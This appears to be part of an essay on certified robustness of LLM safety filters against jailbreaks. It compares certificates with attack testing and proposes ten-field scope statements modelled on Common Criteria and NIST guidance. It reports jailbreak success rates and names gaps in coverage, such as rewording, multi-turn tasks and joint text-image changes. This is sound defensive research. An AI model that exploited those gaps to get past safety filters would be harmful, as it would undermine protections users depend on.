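The certificates for text and images come from tests on models much older or smaller than current ones. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and GPT-4o and LLaVA-Guard from 2024. C3LLM's tests are more recent, but the newest models they cover are from 2025.

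This lag affects the numbers more than the theorems. Randomized smoothing works with any filter, so a developer could apply it to a current one. A better filter would probably flag more of the noisy copies, which would bring the certified radius closer to the maximum the method allows. But it could not exceed that maximum, which depends on the noise, the threshold and the number of copies. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to extend a certificate that covers changes to a few tokens to one that covers a rewrite of the whole request.

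### What a certificate adds to testing

The best argument for certificates is that ordinary tests often make a defence look much stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues tested four defences that use no random noise on each of three open models, using 50 harmful requests. Their attacker had full access to the model and the defence, and designed the attack for both. The model refused none of the attacked requests in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 2% in the other.

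They also showed how a weaker test would have hidden this. Against Llama 3 with one of the defences, a shortened version of the attack succeeded 88% of the time. When they designed the attack without accounting for the defence, it succeeded only 8% of the time.

Most real attackers don't have full access to the system, so these defences may still be useful. But a defender can't tell from a failed attack whether the system is robust or the attacker was too weak. A certificate removes that doubt for attacks within its budget, because its proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches.

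Defences with random noise are particularly hard to assess by testing. Under the same attack, using a 20-token suffix, models protected by three such defences still refused 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues doubt that the defences are this strong. Twenty tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean, and the noise may have made a successful suffix harder to find.

For those defences, a test gives an upper limit on robustness and a certificate gives a lower one. The gap between them is still large. Chen and colleagues' proof covers about two replaced tokens on average, while their attack used 20, so the true limit could be anywhere in between.

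## How a robustness claim should state its scope

Two companies could both advertise a chatbot as "certified against jailbreaks", one because its filter still flags harmful requests after an attacker adds 20 tokens, and the other because faint noise in a picture hardly affects its image encoder. A customer could not tell from the phrase which attacks either product would stop. Makers of ordinary security products face the same problem and partly solve it with a standard document.

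### Security targets

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The maker writes a security target, which describes what the product protects and under what conditions, and a laboratory evaluates the product against it. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a presentation from one such laboratory, the security target first identifies the product and the standards it claims to meet. It then defines the security problem, which consists of threats, the organisation's security rules and assumptions about the product's surroundings. After that, it sets out the objectives that are supposed to solve the problem.

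Common Criteria (2022) defines a threat as a harmful action by an attacker against something of value. One of its examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who copies confidential files from a company network. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a customer with an ordinary account and no copy of the model who wants a harmful answer and is willing to try all day. A buyer can learn much more from that description than from the phrase "jailbreak attacks".

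The maker must link every threat to at least one objective. Some objectives apply to the product and others to its surroundings, such as a locked server room. The laboratory checks only those for the product.

Evaluators treat a maker's assumptions as true and do not test them, so the maker may state assumptions only about the product's surroundings, never about its behaviour. The same rule would improve jailbreak certificates. Erase-and-check, for example, guarantees nothing unless its filter flags the original request. Because this depends on the product's behaviour, the developer would have to measure it, as Kumar and colleagues did. Hybrid smoothing's results for suffixes depend on the system identifying where the attacker's text begins, which the developer would also have to demonstrate.

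Like a security proof, a security target can leave out the most likely attacker. The standard takes the description of the security problem as given, and how the maker arrived at it "falls outside the scope". Evaluators can object to unrealistic assumptions, but a product might still pass with that attacker missing from its list of threats. According to the standard, the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of this description.

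### Threat models for machine learning

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, is a common reference in machine learning. It treats the threat model as part of the defence and says the threat model should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One reason is that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. If a paper says only that a classifier is "robust", critics either cannot disprove the claim or can disprove it too easily.

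The threat model in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023), a paper about training more robust classifiers, has the second problem. The paper states the attacker's goal and knowledge clearly but allows "arbitrary modifications to natural samples of any class". Taken literally, this lets an attacker replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and no classifier could withstand that. The threat model needs to limit the modifications before anyone can test a defence against it.

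The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives an example of a robustness claim limited to attackers who have full access to the model, use certain optimisation methods and change the image by less than 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm. It adds that "fair attackers" must follow these conditions exactly. This makes sense for a researcher testing the claim, but a criminal has no reason to follow the conditions, so users also need to know which attacks the claim leaves out.

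Limiting a robustness claim to certain attack methods makes sense when researchers have only tested the defence. A certificate doesn't need this limit, because it holds for every method. The attacker's knowledge also matters less for a certificate than for a test. Smoothing still works if the attacker has a complete copy of the model, as long as they cannot predict the random noise the running system will use.

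*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attackers by their knowledge, the limits on the changes they can make and the computing effort they need. Effort matters for a chatbot that anyone can query thousands of times, though it is easy to forget when the attack is a single altered photograph.

In their 2025 paper, Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to present certificates as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions". They point out that a radius means little without context, since a radius of 2 might include all the other pictures in one dataset and none in another. They also want papers to compare the computing time and memory that different certificates need, because a customer may lack the resources for the best one.

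Kobeissi recommends similar practices for verified software. As Red Sky Alliance summarizes them, a project should publish a machine-readable list of the modules, properties and platforms with completed proofs, rerun every proof after each change, and state limitations as prominently as capabilities. Kobeissi also describes a four-step review that outsiders can do with ordinary text-editing and command-line tools. In the last step, they compare the public documentation and marketing with the settings the build uses.

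Such a comparison would be just as useful for a certified filter. Suppose a developer certifies a filter with 10,000 noisy copies of each input but checks only 100 in the running product to save money. The published theorem would still be correct, but with hybrid smoothing's alarm threshold, an attack at the edge of the certificate would set off the alarm less than 0.5% of the time.

### Official guidance and law

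*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guidance is voluntary and does not set rules for reporting results, but it explains why such rules would help. Results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because the papers use different assumptions and methods.

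The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is closer to the subject of certificates because it explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, comes close to requiring a scope statement for high-risk AI systems. In the version published in 2024, Article 15 requires these systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 requires their instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider has tested and known circumstances that could affect it. However, the Act doesn't specify how to describe an attacker or measure a change.

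These requirements do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of these "harmonised" standards had appeared, on quality management. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement, but there is no such standard for robustness yet.

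The high-risk rules may never apply to many chatbots. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models, and those rules have applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers developers to a code of practice instead.

### Ten fields for a jailbreak certificate

These documents are not specifically about jailbreak certificates, but together they suggest what such a certificate should state. The five items that describe a cryptographic claim are not quite enough, because a certificate for a filter also depends on sampling, covers only some inputs and may make the filter worse for harmless users. The table gives a source for each field and an earlier case where the information mattered.

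| Field | Source | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Component certified: filter, encoder or whole system | Common Criteria, which requires the maker to identify the product | Xia and colleagues certified a picture's features, but not the model's answer |
| Inputs the attacker controls | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, under capabilities | The Terrapin attacker changed SSH's message count before encryption began |
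| Measure and size of the change | *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* | An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only 0.33/255 per colour value if every value changes |
| What counts as harm, and who judges it | *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, under goals | Franco's five AI judges labelled between 20% and 67% of the candidate answers harmful |
| One query or many | *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, under effort | A 1% chance of success per try becomes 63% over 100 independent tries |
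| Confidence and sampling | Cullen and colleagues, who separate exact from high-probability methods | Cheng and colleagues reported a radius of 8 from a sample that allowed at most 7 |
| Share of inputs certified | Vassilev and colleagues, who note that smoothing certifies only some inputs | Cohen and colleagues' radius of 3.0 held for 12% of ImageNet test pictures |
| Cost to harmless use | Vassilev and colleagues, who want robustness and accuracy evaluated together | A filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100% |
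| Model version and settings | Kobeissi, on listing what has a proof on which platform | libcrux generated different keys from the same seed on two ARM machines |
| Known exclusions | Kobeissi, on stating limitations prominently | seL4's developers say openly that their assumption about information leaks is false |

The third field should include an everyday example as well as a norm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that had marked about 4,600 page images as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, which can change many colour values by large amounts, rather than calculating the smallest effective change to the pixels. A buyer who reads only "ℓ2 radius of 0.5" may not realise that it excludes most such changes.

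The version field needs more than a product name, because a model and its quantized copy can share one. Developers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with less precision, to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues warn that quantization can make a model less robust. A certificate computed with the full model does not automatically apply to the quantized copy.

For systems that accept text and images, the second field should also state whether the attacker can change both at once. Vassilev and colleagues expect defences that consider changes to only one kind of input to be weak, because researchers have found efficient ways to attack several together. Readers might take separate text and image budgets as a joint guarantee if they don't know that two certificates, each valid alone, can fail when both inputs change.

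### A scope statement for hybrid smoothing

Delattre and colleagues write in their abstract that, to their knowledge, they provide the first certificate of its kind against "joint discrete-token and continuous-image perturbations" for a safety filter that judges text and images together. This is a fair description of their theorem. An expert can learn from it that they certified a filter, that the attacker can alter both inputs, and roughly what kind of change the certificate covers. But the abstract contains no figures, so even an expert cannot tell how large an attack the filter withstands or how often. The full paper has enough information for a statement like this:

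> This certificate covers only the verdict "Unsafe" that the filter LLaVA-Guard gives to a caption and picture together, not a chatbot's answers. LLaVA-Guard judges harm by a fixed written policy. The attacker may add tokens to the caption and change the picture by a limited ℓ2 distance, and the system must know where the added tokens begin. Against three added tokens and a distance of 0.5, 38% of the test pairs have a certificate (σ = 0.5). Each certificate is based on 10,000 noisy copies and has 99% confidence. The system raises an alarm if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of copies. No information is given about false alarms on harmless pairs, repeated attempts, the model version, the picture size or which attacks are not covered.

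The statement gives the share of pairs certified at a fixed budget instead of the average image radius of 3.76, because a buyer can't tell from an average how many pairs reach it. Even the 38% is slightly unclear, because Delattre and colleagues don't say whether it refers to all 400 pairs or only to the 100 behind their main averages. If it refers to the 100, and the other 300 have no certificate, the method certified fewer than 10% of the full set at this budget.

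They document the definition of harm best. An appendix prints the whole policy, which covers violence, self-harm, weapons, crime, illegal drugs, sexual exploitation of minors, hate and animal cruelty. Two of its instructions would matter to a buyer. The filter must judge only the user's latest message, so the certificate doesn't cover a harmful task spread over several messages. It must also answer "Safe" if the intent is ambiguous, so it should let doubtful cases through.

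False alarms are the most important field the paper leaves open, because nobody can decide whether to use the filter without knowing how many ordinary messages it would block. Testing harmless memes in the same way would provide this information.

The other omissions are smaller. The paper names LLaVA-Guard but doesn't give its size or release, and it doesn't name the model that removes noise from the pictures. It also doesn't give the size of the pictures or the scale of their colour values, both of which affect what a distance of 0.5 means. It doesn't discuss what happens when an attacker submits the same pair a hundred times.

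The paper's limitations section covers the computation required, lower accuracy, bounds that may be too pessimistic, and the rarity of harm that appears only when text and image are combined. These are mostly limits of the method that other researchers would care about. A customer would want a list of attacks the robustness claim doesn't cover, such as rewording the caption or uploading a new picture.

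### Long statements and inattentive readers

A common objection to disclosure is that people don't read it. Common Criteria shows the risk, since its introductory part alone has 167 pages. Its security targets are supposed to be easier to use, and atsec says they should address users and not rely on documents that readers may not have. The statement above takes less than a minute to read, and developers could put the remaining details in a machine-readable file of the type Kobeissi recommends.

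Some evidence comes from differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics about a group so that they reveal very little about any one person. Some of the first smoothing certificates also used its mathematics. Cullen and colleagues warn that makers of such systems may be tempted to hide how much usefulness they gave up for privacy, or how much privacy they gave up for usefulness, and that the guarantee can then serve as advertising. They cite user studies by Xiong and colleagues (2020) and Smart and colleagues (2022) as examples of research into how expectations of privacy shape people's habits and how explaining the technique can increase their confidence in it.

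However, people can feel confident in a guarantee without understanding it, and a clear explanation of a weak guarantee could lead them to trust it more than they should. A better test of scope statements would show people a statement and several attacks, then ask which attacks the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues call for research into how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations, but until someone does it, the case for short statements rests mainly on common sense.

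A scope statement can be useful even if most customers skip it, because auditors, competitors and journalists will read it and can compare it with the product.

### Exclusions as excuses

Companies could also use a list of exclusions to avoid responsibility, much as the makers of confidential computing hardware responded to physical attacks by pointing to their published threat models. Common Criteria also allows this. If nobody can supply the evidence needed to evaluate another company's component, the maker counts the component as part of the product's surroundings, and the document requires only that it "works as intended". An AI developer could treat a safety filter bought from a supplier the same way, even if the filter is the main protection against jailbreaks.

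The standard also suggests a remedy, because it requires the maker to link every threat to an objective. A scope statement could name the measure that deals with each excluded attack. An entry might read "Reworded requests: no certificate, tested every month, accounts suspended after repeated alarms". If an entry is empty, the buyer at least knows that nothing protects against that attack.

Dating the statement also helps, because it shows whether a company published an exclusion before an attack, when customers could still protect themselves, or only afterwards, as an excuse. Bhargavan advises anyone for whom side channels are a crucial threat to talk to Cryspen before using libcrux. That warning is useful to a bank choosing a library this year, but it was less useful to anyone who had already chosen libcrux because of Cryspen's earlier, less careful announcement.

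A headline claim can mislead even when it comes with a complete list of exclusions. In Franco's tests, rewording accounted for nearly all of the successful jailbreaks against two models. A certification "against jailbreaks, except rewording" would therefore leave out the attacks that customers most need to know about. "Certified to keep flagging a harmful request after up to 20 added tokens" is less impressive, but it would not mislead someone who skipped the small print.

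### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Cryptographers usually reject the last objection, that a public list of gaps tells attackers where to look. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* applies this principle to classifiers by assuming the attacker has complete knowledge of the model. NIST already publishes an index of attack types and discusses the limits of common defences, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from reading that a certificate for added tokens does not cover rewording.

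The objection is more convincing for details about individual inputs, since an attacker can use those inputs' certificates to find smaller successful changes. But a developer can publish the share of inputs certified at each budget and keep each input's radius and vote count private.

A list of the harmful requests that have no certificate would be even more useful to an attacker, especially if it covered the most dangerous topics. Regulators and auditors have good reason to ask for it, since an average can hide a complete lack of protection for one severe type of harm. The developer could show them the list in confidence and publish only the totals. Anyone who finds a new bug should also report it privately first, so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn the details.
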